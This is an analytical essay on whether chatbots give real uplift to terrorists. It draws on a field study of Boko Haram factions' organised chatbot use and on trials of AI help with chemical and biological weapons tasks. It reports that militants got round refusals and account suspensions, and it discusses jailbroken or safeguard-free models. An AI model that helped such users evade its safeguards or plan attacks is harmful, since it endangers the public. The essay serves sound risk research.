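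Cases against AI companies are more likely to address uplift directly, because the company has a strong reason to argue that its answers made no difference. OpenAI has already said roughly this about Florida. A court could test the argument by giving the accused's questions to several people who have a search engine but no chatbot and don't know what answers the accused received. If they found equivalent answers in a few minutes, OpenAI would be right that the information was easy to find, though the court would still have to consider whether the accused would have bothered to look. If they took days or failed, it would be hard to maintain that the information was readily available online.

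Even a strong case would show only that uplift happened once. To estimate how often it happens, researchers would need to apply the same checks to every plot in which police seized a device, including those where the suspect used no AI and those where the weapon failed. Prosecutors could make that much easier by routinely recording what the suspect could do before he first used a chatbot, what else he read or watched, which requests the chatbot refused, and what he did after a refusal.

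## Weapons and tactics: what former Boko Haram members report

Court records rarely show what an attacker could do before he used a chatbot. Antonia Juelich got better evidence by asking former Boko Haram members how their factions had worked before and after adopting AI. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published her study in July 2026, and HSToday calls it the first field study of AI adoption by an active terrorist organisation.

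Boko Haram has two rival factions: Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with Islamic State, and a group usually called JAS. The insurgency had been going on for 13 years when OpenAI released ChatGPT. It has killed about 43,000 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, so its fighters are experienced.

### The interviews

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria. In France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), she said that she had worked on the case for almost a decade and that people still needed a lot of persuading to talk. That explains how she got access, but not how she chose the 27. If she looked for people who knew about AI, they can describe how the factions used it but not how common its use was.

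Press accounts disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of them to 2023 and 2024, while France 24 puts the latest in mid-2025. Juelich wrote in December that she conducted them in summer 2025 and early 2026. The earlier dates are probably those of the events her interviewees described. eNCA reported that the study covered AI use from 2023 through 2024, and that one man could speak about 2025. Some interviewees were therefore recalling events from two or three years earlier, when chatbots were much weaker than they are now.

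HSToday's long summary doesn't explain how Juelich checked what she was told. Members of rival factions gave similar accounts, which is some reassurance because they had less opportunity to agree on a story. Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to find, but neither his comment nor the agreement between factions verifies any particular anecdote.

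### Training and the AI units

Former ISWAP members described repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025, led by foreign operatives linked to Islamic State. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. In *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026), a former commander says he first saw OpenAI's logo at a session where dozens of members sat around a big screen while trainers they called "the white guys" showed them how to use chatbots.

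According to ASIS International, Islamic State also supplied laptops and paid subscriptions, and gave further training online. Its involvement is plausible because ISWAP belongs to its network, but the public evidence is mostly former members' accounts of their visitors. JAS members said they were trained through different jihadist contacts.

These accounts are hard to reconcile with Islamic State's public guidance on AI, which did not discuss planning attacks. Juelich's explanation, given in the podcast *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), is that armed groups have reasons to conceal how they use AI and that much of this use leaves no trace online. If she is right, researchers who study only magazines and chat rooms will underestimate how much these groups use AI.

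Both factions set up AI units of five to 20 people. CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* says their members included bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers. Fighters passed questions up to commanders or to the unit, whose staff consulted the chatbots and sent back advice. Only mid-ranking commanders and above could use the tools themselves, because the leaders rely heavily on coercion and don't trust their foot soldiers.

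HSToday suggests that this way of organising makes the capability more durable than any one member's knowledge. That is partly right, since accounts and habits can survive a member's death. But Islamic State's bombs got worse in Mosul when its engineers died, and a unit that lost its bomb-makers would also lose the people best able to notice a chatbot's wrong answer.

### What the factions used AI for

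Former Boko Haram members told Juelich that AI was used at nearly every stage of an operation. In planning, commanders asked it for tactical advice and for ideas on how to respond to new army measures. One former fighter said his faction had once sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60, and that they learned from AI that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. Commanders might have reached that conclusion from the losses alone.

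The change since AI is clearest in how fighters repair and use weapons. Both factions seize much of their equipment from soldiers. When they captured something unfamiliar, they used to ask contacts in the jihadist network, then wait for a reply or for a trainer to arrive. Now commanders ask a chatbot at the camp how to use and maintain it. The help was available before, so the gain is mostly in speed. That can still matter a lot in a war, because fighters can start using captured weapons sooner.

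A former JAS commander said that AI's advice had made the faction's bombs more powerful, and eNCA reported that chatbots had also introduced new types of explosive device. But Juelich also heard of members who died in experiments after following a chatbot's instructions. It's unclear whether the instructions were wrong or the members carried them out badly.

Drones may be the best evidence that AI increased ISWAP's capabilities. Former members told Juelich that the group had spent a long time trying to arm drones, using the internet and foreign assistance, before AI gave them specific answers that helped them succeed. But people tend to credit the last source they consulted, even if earlier ones helped more, so these accounts may overstate AI's role.

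The finding on secrecy has the least supporting evidence. HSToday and ASIS International both list operational security among the uses, but neither gives an example of a chatbot's advice on it. The trainers supplied the encryption software on the factions' laptops.

After an operation, members asked chatbots what had gone wrong and how to do better next time. This might encourage a group to examine its failures more carefully. The quality of the answers must have varied, though, because they were based only on the fighters' own accounts of the battle, and fighters often don't know why they lost.

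### The motorcycle jumps

Attackers can still have much work to do after a chatbot answers their question. The Nigerian military had dug trenches around its bases. ISWAP members who had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film asked AI how to do the same over a trench, then practised. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. A former member told Juelich that the fighters could clear the trenches the next time they attacked.

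If those figures include everyone who tried, 69% died. The advice evidently did not replace practice, and the fighters might have learned as much from the film and practice alone. Klein said in Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026) that AI allows "trial and error without necessarily having to try". The fighters still had to try the motorcycles and explosives, though Klein's claim may be true of comparing plans on paper.

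The story also shows why a group may gain more than a lone attacker. Suppose each person who attempts something difficult has a 31% chance of success, about the rate in the motorcycle training:

*Chance that at least one person succeeds = 1 − (1 − 0.31)^number of people*

A group willing to sacrifice its members can turn mediocre advice into a working method. A lone attacker gets one attempt and will probably fail, perhaps fatally. If ten people try, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%, and that person can then teach the others.

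Groups are better able to act on good advice, and they have experienced members who are much better equipped than an isolated teenager to recognise bad advice. Former members told Juelich that chatbots made things up and that they sometimes had to "supplement with our brain".

The captured weapons suggest that Hall was only partly right to expect groups to gain less because they have specialists to ask. The factions had specialists, but they were often far away and slow to answer. Members still saw their shortage of technical expertise, including skill in using AI, as their main limitation.

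### Refusals and the companies' replies

Chatbots refused some of the factions' requests, and companies suspended some of the factions' accounts, but former members called these obstacles manageable. HSToday reports that trained members got past some restrictions and could ask outside trainers for help when a chatbot refused. Some questions, possibly including the one about motorcycles, were harmless in themselves, but others concerned explosives and planning attacks.

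OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that its systems are designed to refuse requests about building weapons or facilitating violence, and that it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with police. Anthropic described similar safeguards and said "No single company can counter these threats alone". The former members, however, reported that they had encountered such safeguards and found ways around them.

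AI companies also said that their protections had improved significantly since the period Juelich studied, according to ASIS International. This is a fair point, since the study covers chatbots from 2024 and does not assess whether the factions' methods would work on the latest models. Juelich welcomes the improvements but points to evidence that people can still jailbreak recent models. The factions have also had nearly two years to improve, so it's hard to guess who is ahead.

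### How much weight the accounts can bear

First-hand testimony about terrorists' use of AI is extremely rare, and it covers things that no test of a chatbot could reveal, such as who was allowed to ask questions and what people did with the answers. It is much better evidence of how the factions used AI than of how much AI improved them, because former members can reliably remember attending a training session but can't know how good their bombs would have been without a chatbot.

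They may also have had reasons to exaggerate. A former commander might enjoy describing a sophisticated organisation, or think that a researcher interested in AI wants to hear that it mattered. Others might blame AI for their own ideas. The deaths and errors they reported make exaggeration somewhat less likely, since people who wanted only to impress would probably have left them out. Rebecca Hersman, who proposed the "fusion center", told the Washington Examiner that testimony like this is "not perfect" alone but could be very valuable when combined with other information.

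Attack data could provide some of that information. Nigerian army records might show whether ISWAP began attacking with smaller units, or whether its motorcycles crossed trenches that had previously stopped them. The interviews would look much less reliable if the records showed neither change. If the records showed both, they would confirm that tactics changed, but not that AI was the reason.

To isolate AI's effect, researchers could compare areas whose commanders attended the training with areas whose commanders did not:

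*Estimated effect = change in trained areas − change in other areas*

Suppose deaths per attack rose from four to six in the trained areas and from four to five elsewhere. The estimated effect would be one extra death per attack. But leaders probably sent their best commanders to the training, and foreign visitors may have taught them other skills, so the estimate could be too high. It could also be too low, because the AI units passed advice to commanders who had never attended. Juelich acknowledges that too many other influences are involved to say clearly that AI made a group more powerful. Outsiders would also find it very hard to measure some of the claimed benefits, such as fewer deaths among the group's own fighters.

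Captured laptops would be more useful than casualty figures, because investigators could match dated chatbot conversations with recovered weapons, as they might in the Delhi case. AI companies may also have some of these conversations, but they would need to identify the accounts to find them.

### Small gains and other groups

Tricia Bacon, a terrorism researcher at American University, thinks the change from AI is mostly incremental. On the podcast with Byman and colleagues, she estimated that AI typically improves some activities of some groups by 5% or 10%, perhaps 20%. These figures are informed impressions, not measurements. She thinks AI might matter more to new organisations that build their methods around it from the start.

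Juelich agrees that the gains are mostly in efficiency, but stresses that they compound. If AI made a group 10% more effective at each of four stages of an operation, and the effects multiplied, the group would be about 46% more effective overall. According to her report, as quoted by ASIS International, parallel improvements "enabled complex operations" that no single enhancement would make possible. But she doesn't claim in the study that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible.

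It is unclear whether other groups do the same. Juelich infers that similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates, because the organisation spreads technical skills across its network. Klein sees no reason to expect other groups to use AI differently. *Al‑Qaida and the Islamic State are both adopting AI* (Harmouch, 2026) emphasises how differently those two movements think about the technology.

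In Somalia, by contrast, the government has gained more from AI than al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate, according to Bacon, who recently visited. Cameras that track vehicles have made it much harder for the group to use car bombs in Mogadishu. American air strikes discourage its members from using phones and the internet, and the group is already busy learning to use drones. Bacon admits she doesn't know everything al-Shabaab is doing, but its situation suggests that a group needs some safety and spare time to adopt AI as thoroughly as Juelich's interviewees described.

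### Mass-casualty weapons

Some former members said they were open to mass-casualty weapons, and some said the group had considered them. Juelich said on the podcast that the leadership had apparently discussed biological weapons, which seemed out of reach. The leaders disagreed about releasing such a weapon but not about acquiring one, which suggests that some saw value in having it as a threat, even if they would not have used it.

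This is evidence of interest rather than of a weapons programme. The Decoder quotes Juelich as saying that "Boko Haram's use of AI remains conventional", but she also warns that possible chemical and biological misuse should be taken seriously. She considers chemical weapons the more realistic danger for now. Her interviews give little reason to think that a chatbot would have enabled the factions to acquire either type of weapon, since even their conventional experiments caused deaths and depended on people who already knew how to build bombs.

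## Chemical and biological agents: what the trials measured

Boko Haram's leaders apparently saw biological weapons as too difficult to obtain. Researchers can test whether AI changes that for other people through controlled trials, done on paper or with harmless materials. The results so far look contradictory. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it in one trial, but no more likely to complete the task in another.

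The results differ mainly because the more accurate novices were answering questions, while the others were working in a laboratory. Other trials only asked people to write a plan. Researchers call a gain on any of these tasks "uplift", which causes a lot of confusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term, partly because the word covers distinct research questions and partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

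### Answers, plans and laboratory work

A person can do well on a biology test and still write a hopeless plan, because a plan needs many correct pieces of information that fit together, and a single bad mistake can ruin it. Even someone with a good plan can ruin the experiment if they lack the skill to carry it out.

Tacit knowledge accounts for much of the gap between plans and experiments. Laboratory workers learn through practice to keep samples clean and to notice when something looks wrong. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that a lack of skill, more than a lack of knowledge, often stops untrained people in biology. When they tried out a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, it frequently told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Anyone who had used the equipment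 before would have ignored this instruction, but a beginner might look for the button.

By early 2025, models answered questions so well that it had become important to know whether they could also help novices do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. This was still unclear, although OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026).

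### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

The largest published effect of AI access is on answering questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight biology tests. Some could use several leading models from the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while others had the web but no AI. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

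It is easy to misread this number. Zhang and colleagues label the interval an odds ratio, which means that 4.16 multiplies the odds of a correct answer:

*Odds = chance of being right ÷ chance of being wrong*

Novices with AI were right over 17% of the time, compared with roughly 5% for novices with only the web. That is between three and four times as often, though they were still wrong more than four times in five. The reported figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so it multiplies the odds of being right. At 5% accuracy the odds are 5 to 95, or 0.053, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives 0.219, or a chance of about 18%, which fits the reported accuracy. Multiplying the 5% chance itself by 4.16 would have given 21%.

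The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, which reflects uncertainty due to chance, runs from 2.63 to 6.87. If many teams repeated the study and calculated an interval in the same way, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true value. The range corresponds to an accuracy of 12% to 27% with AI, if accuracy without it is 5%. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that AI made no difference. The whole interval is well above 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the result. But the interval doesn't measure whether the questions resemble what an attacker would need to know.

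Only 10 of the 57 participants, all from non-STEM backgrounds, answered the questions from six of the eight tests, alternating between AI and the web. The other 47 did the coding tasks. Some participants had experience evaluating language models, so they may have been better at using AI than most novices.

The novices with AI beat experts who had only the web on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices could take an hour and a half or more. On one of the coding tests, where all the participants received the key scientific paper at the start, the novices with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers suspect that having the paper removed most of AI's advantage. If so, much of the models' help on the other tests came from finding and selecting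 information, and they would help less with a task for which the user already has good instructions.

These results don't mean that AI makes a biological attack four times as likely, because an attack also takes practical skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to make a weapon. Without AI, 50 of them learn enough to try, and the ten who also have the skill succeed. With AI, 180 learn enough. If only two of the extra 130 have the skill, successes rise from ten to 12, or by 20%. If the extra people are as skilled as the original 50, successes rise to 36. A test of knowledge can't show which outcome is closer to the truth.

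### Written plans

In the trial that Hall cited, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a language model. The results, published in 2024, showed no significant difference between the two groups. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the p-value as 0.64. This means that if AI had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least as large as the one RAND found about 64% of the time. But 15 teams are too few to rule out a fairly large effect, and RAND used models from the summer of 2023, so the trial is now mostly of historical interest.

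Gupta and colleagues, of Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger trial of an unreleased model and published it in July 2026. They collected plans from 527 "teams", most of which were probably one person, since the paper's conclusion calls them participants. For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, they chose people who had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the field. One group wrote plans with the model, another used web search alone, and a third wrote plans without the model and then revised them with its help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which involved AI.

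The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, equal to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and present both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards and reported that the model no longer exceeded the limit. The biological plans showed the least uplift. The chemical plans showed no scientific improvement, although people who revised a plan with AI improved its practical organisation.

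AI may provide some uplift even when a result falls below this threshold. On a scale from 0% to 100%, a tenth of the range is ten percentage points. If AI raised a plan's estimated chance of causing mass casualties from 2% to 10%, that chance would be five times as high, but the uplift would still not count as material. The rule is reasonable for avoiding false alarms but poor at detecting small increases in the chance of a disaster.

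Gupta and colleagues also found that good instruction did not reliably produce better plans. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better for 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans, yet the science in those plans was no better than in plans people made with a search engine. This is a strong reason not to infer uplift from the quality of a chatbot's answers.

People with more training have gained more. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote a protocol for a difficult task in virology. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The twelve biologists who used Claude Mythos Preview, with its safeguards removed, averaged 4.3 failures and did significantly better than the six who had only the web. The ten who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6, and nobody in the trial produced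 a complete protocol.

A drop from 6.6 failures to 4.3 may seem unimportant, since either number would ruin the experiment. But progress of this kind could have little effect for a while and then a large one. Suppose that each of the 18 failures is equally likely and that they are independent, which is surely too simple:

*Chance of a protocol with no critical failure = (1 − average number of failures ÷ 18)^18*

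The chance is about 0.03% at an average of 6.6 failures, 0.7% at 4.3, and 15% at 1.8, the level below which Anthropic would consider the result notable. A series of trials in which nobody writes a working protocol is therefore less reassuring if the average number of failures keeps falling. Anthropic also warned that a large gap would remain between having a perfect protocol and carrying it out, because the work is difficult even for experts.

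### Beam and the model already available

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the company tested whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from models that people could already download. It gave ten novices Beam and ten others Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using only the assigned model. Nobody did any laboratory work.

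Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but most of that difference came from one person who scored 56 with Kimi K3. The other nine people in that group averaged about 1.1. Reflection acknowledges that the difference between the two groups is not statistically significant.

The trial gives some weak evidence that Beam is no more helpful than Kimi K3. Reflection went further and concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift in biology. The trial can't support this, because it had no comparison group using only the web. It was also very small. If 26% of novices could write a good plan with a given model, about 5% of ten-person groups would still include nobody who did. The person who scored 56 deserves more attention than the median of zero, since one capable user could be enough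 to cause a disaster. It would be useful to know whether that person was unusually able, used the model unusually well, or was lucky.

Comparing a new model with an existing one is a sensible way to decide whether to release it, but it does not show the combined effect of many releases. A group with web access but no AI would have needed only ten more volunteers, and it would have shown how much both models helped compared with the web alone. Reflection says it has begun work on laboratory trials for more capable models.

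### In the laboratory

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a common, harmless procedure. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 and the web completed it on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the web. After a second attempt, four of the five with ChatGPT had succeeded. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that three of the five with only the web had also succeeded by then, but the individual attempts they describe include only two successes in that group.

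The pilot suggests uplift but can't establish it. If ChatGPT had made no difference, chance would still produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour about 26% of the time, given four successes among ten people. Experts also helped volunteers who got stuck, which makes the result harder to interpret. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledged these limits and mainly wanted to learn how to run such a study.

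The best laboratory evidence comes from Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the web, and 76 to use the web alone. The participants worked for eight weeks on five tasks that resemble the work of making a virus but use safe materials. Those with AI could choose among the leading models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

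Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%), so AI gave no uplift on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With the low success rate they saw, a trial would have only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

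Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and more of them reached each of 21 stages, out of 22 tracked. After seeing how few had finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Someone with a 30% chance of success would have about a 43% chance with AI, but the true effect could be anything from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling. Unlike Zhang's 4.16, this figure multiplies the chance itself. The estimate makes a fourfold uplift in the laboratory unlikely, at least for those novices and those models.

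Some of the novices' trouble came from bad information rather than a lack of tacit knowledge. With only the web, 55% of participants completed a task that the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher, because it depended heavily on careful handling and judging by eye. AI also seemed to help most on this task. Of the participants with AI, 69% succeeded, and they finished about six days sooner. AI helped much less with a task that required exact technical choices, because the models frequently gave wrong answers. Better models could fix that problem without teaching anyone a physical skill.

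Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Videos can show movements that are hard to describe, so the group with only web access still had a useful source.

Over the eight weeks, people who used AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. This is a good reason to be careful with anyone's impression of how much a chatbot contributed, including a former militant's.

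Hong and colleagues made the work easier than it would be for an attacker by providing a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials. They also divided the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to complete a whole project. The success rates therefore don't estimate how often a terrorist would succeed.

### Why the results differ

The difference in tasks probably explains most of the gap between Zhang's result and Active Site's. A novice can copy a correct answer from a chatbot without understanding it, but he has to carry out an experiment himself. The age of the models doesn't explain the gap, because both studies used much the same models from mid-2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also concludes from the two studies that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

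Model age matters more when comparing results across years. RAND tested models from 2023, and all the laboratory results come from models now more than a year old. Models have improved greatly since then, so the Active Site trial is much better evidence about attackers in 2025 than about an attacker starting today.

The participants' skill probably matters too. Novices have the most to learn but may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer, while experts can use the model well but need it less. According to the review, people with basic university training may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and check the replies. Active Site found no sign that people with more biology experience gained more from AI, but it could examine only one task, and everyone in the trial was close to a beginner.

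An exercise that Anthropic reported in June 2026 suggests how much trained people might gain from AI. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled in using AI, designed ways to protect a crop from an imaginary disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist outperformed all three teams with a specialist. The teams had 16 hours for work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. No team worked without AI, so that estimate is a guess, and six teams is a very small sample. The work was also done only on paper. Still, an attacker with a biology degree who can use AI to work like a specialist may be a more realistic concern than one who knows nothing about the subject.

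Safeguards also differed between the trials. Active Site switched off the filters, and Anthropic removed its model's refusals. Testing without safeguards is the right way to measure what someone could do with a jailbroken or stripped model, but it exaggerates what an ordinary customer could do if the safeguards work. RAND's teams used models that sometimes refused, so the lack of uplift may be partly due to refusals rather than the models' lack of ability.

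Zhang and colleagues reported that 89.6% of the participants with AI had little difficulty with safeguards. But by their own description of the method, these were people who gave no indication of difficulty in what they wrote, which would include anyone who met a refusal and didn't mention it. Many of the questions were also about ordinary biology, which a chatbot has no reason to refuse. The figure is therefore weak evidence about how the same people would have fared with a plainly dangerous request.

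### Chemicals and toxins

Nearly all the laboratory evidence concerns work related to viruses or bacteria, and it may not apply to chemical weapons. Chemists also rely on tacit knowledge, but their mistakes are different and can injure them immediately. A chemical attacker has to make all the substance he wants to use, because it won't reproduce. Help with a small experiment may therefore not help him much if he can't make more.

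The chemical part of Gupta's trial, the largest controlled test of planning, had about 45 people in each of its three groups and found no material uplift. Anthropic's evidence is more worrying. Its April 2026 assessment of chemical risks relied on two experts' judgement. For Claude Mythos 5 in June, the company also compared non-experts who used the model with a group that had only the web, and reported significant uplift. The participants' uplift was moderate on average.

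The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the companies tested different models and Anthropic's participants seem to have had much more education, since it says the exercise involved people with doctorates who were not experts in the field. Their plans were plausible on paper, but Anthropic says that problems of scale and untested physics would still limit such attacks. The model's answers also included invented quantities, worded as confidently as the ones it had looked up, so users had to recalculate them to find the errors, which a trained chemist might do but a novice probably couldn't.

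There is even less evidence for other models. Reflection assessed Beam's chemical risk partly with 408 multiple-choice questions. The model got 62.4% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. Reflection reported no trial with people. A multiple-choice score measures what a model knows but shows very little about what someone could do with its help.

Toxins are poisons that living things produce. Researchers often group them with pathogens, although toxins, like chemical weapons, don't spread from person to person. Gupta and colleagues included toxins in their biological category, but they assigned a particular agent for each category, so their result isn't separate evidence about toxins in general.

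Evidence about toxins comes mostly from failed plots. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, cites an Indian research institute's count of more than 40 plots and incidents involving ricin, a plant toxin, since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, generally because the attackers' preparations were crude. This record is reassuring, but even if each attempt had a 7% chance of causing mass casualties, there would be about a 5% chance that none of 40 attempts did. Police also stopped some plots early, so the record doesn't show how those would have ended.

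Police in the Indian state of Gujarat uncovered another ricin plot in November 2025. The main suspect, a doctor, had allegedly used search engines and at least one chatbot in his research. Investigators concluded that he had not managed to produce the toxin before police found him, although his medical training and alleged handler from Islamic State's Afghan branch made him better placed than most lone attackers. His failure doesn't show whether the chatbot brought him any closer to producing it. There seems to be no published controlled trial of how much AI helps with toxins specifically, and none in which novices did chemical laboratory work.

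### A trial that could settle the dispute

The most useful next step would be a larger version of Active Site's trial that uses current models and recruits both complete novices and people with a science degree but no specialist training. The graduates matter because developers' first biological thresholds mainly concern people with some basic training. Everyone would work on the same harmless project from beginning to end. Researchers would randomly assign them to use the web alone, the web and a commercial chatbot with its safeguards on, or the web and the same model with its safeguards off. Comparing the two AI groups would measure the safeguards' effect.

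Researchers should also give the same people a knowledge test and have them write a plan before they enter the laboratory. No published trial has connected all three measures. If the people whose answers and plans improved most with AI were also the ones who succeeded in the laboratory, companies could rely much more on cheap written tests. Otherwise, a fourfold gain in accuracy would be very weak evidence of danger.

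The number of people such a trial needs depends on how hard the project is. If 6.6% of the web group succeeded, as in Active Site's trial, researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because an easy task leaves no room for improvement. That makes sense if AI has a huge effect, but using such tasks to detect a moderate effect would be very expensive. A project that more of the web group could finish would need far fewer people. Researchers could then find out which stages AI helps with by letting everyone who failed one stage start the next one anyway, as Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest.

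If trained people with AI finished the whole project several times as often as those without it, sceptics could no longer argue that the need for practical skill cancels out the benefit of better information. If the people with AI wrote far better plans but finished no more often, even after several months, the case for burdensome restrictions on biology questions would be much weaker. The most difficult result for safeguards would be no effect for novices and a large one for people with degrees, because they would have to stop the users who most resemble legitimate scientists.

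Such results would probably change opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk converged after respondents saw Active Site's results and one another's predictions. The respondents also thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely, evidently because they expected other obstacles to remain. This is only an opinion, but no laboratory trial can replace it, because a trial can't measure how many people want to start an epidemic or how many of them the police would catch.

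Chemicals and toxins need a separate trial, using a safe substance that requires similar care to make. Speed matters for all of these studies. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, but the results came out six months later, after companies had released newer models. A laboratory that kept the same project and equipment ready could repeat the trial each year with new volunteers, including a new web-only group, to show whether the gap between writing a plan and carrying it out is closing.
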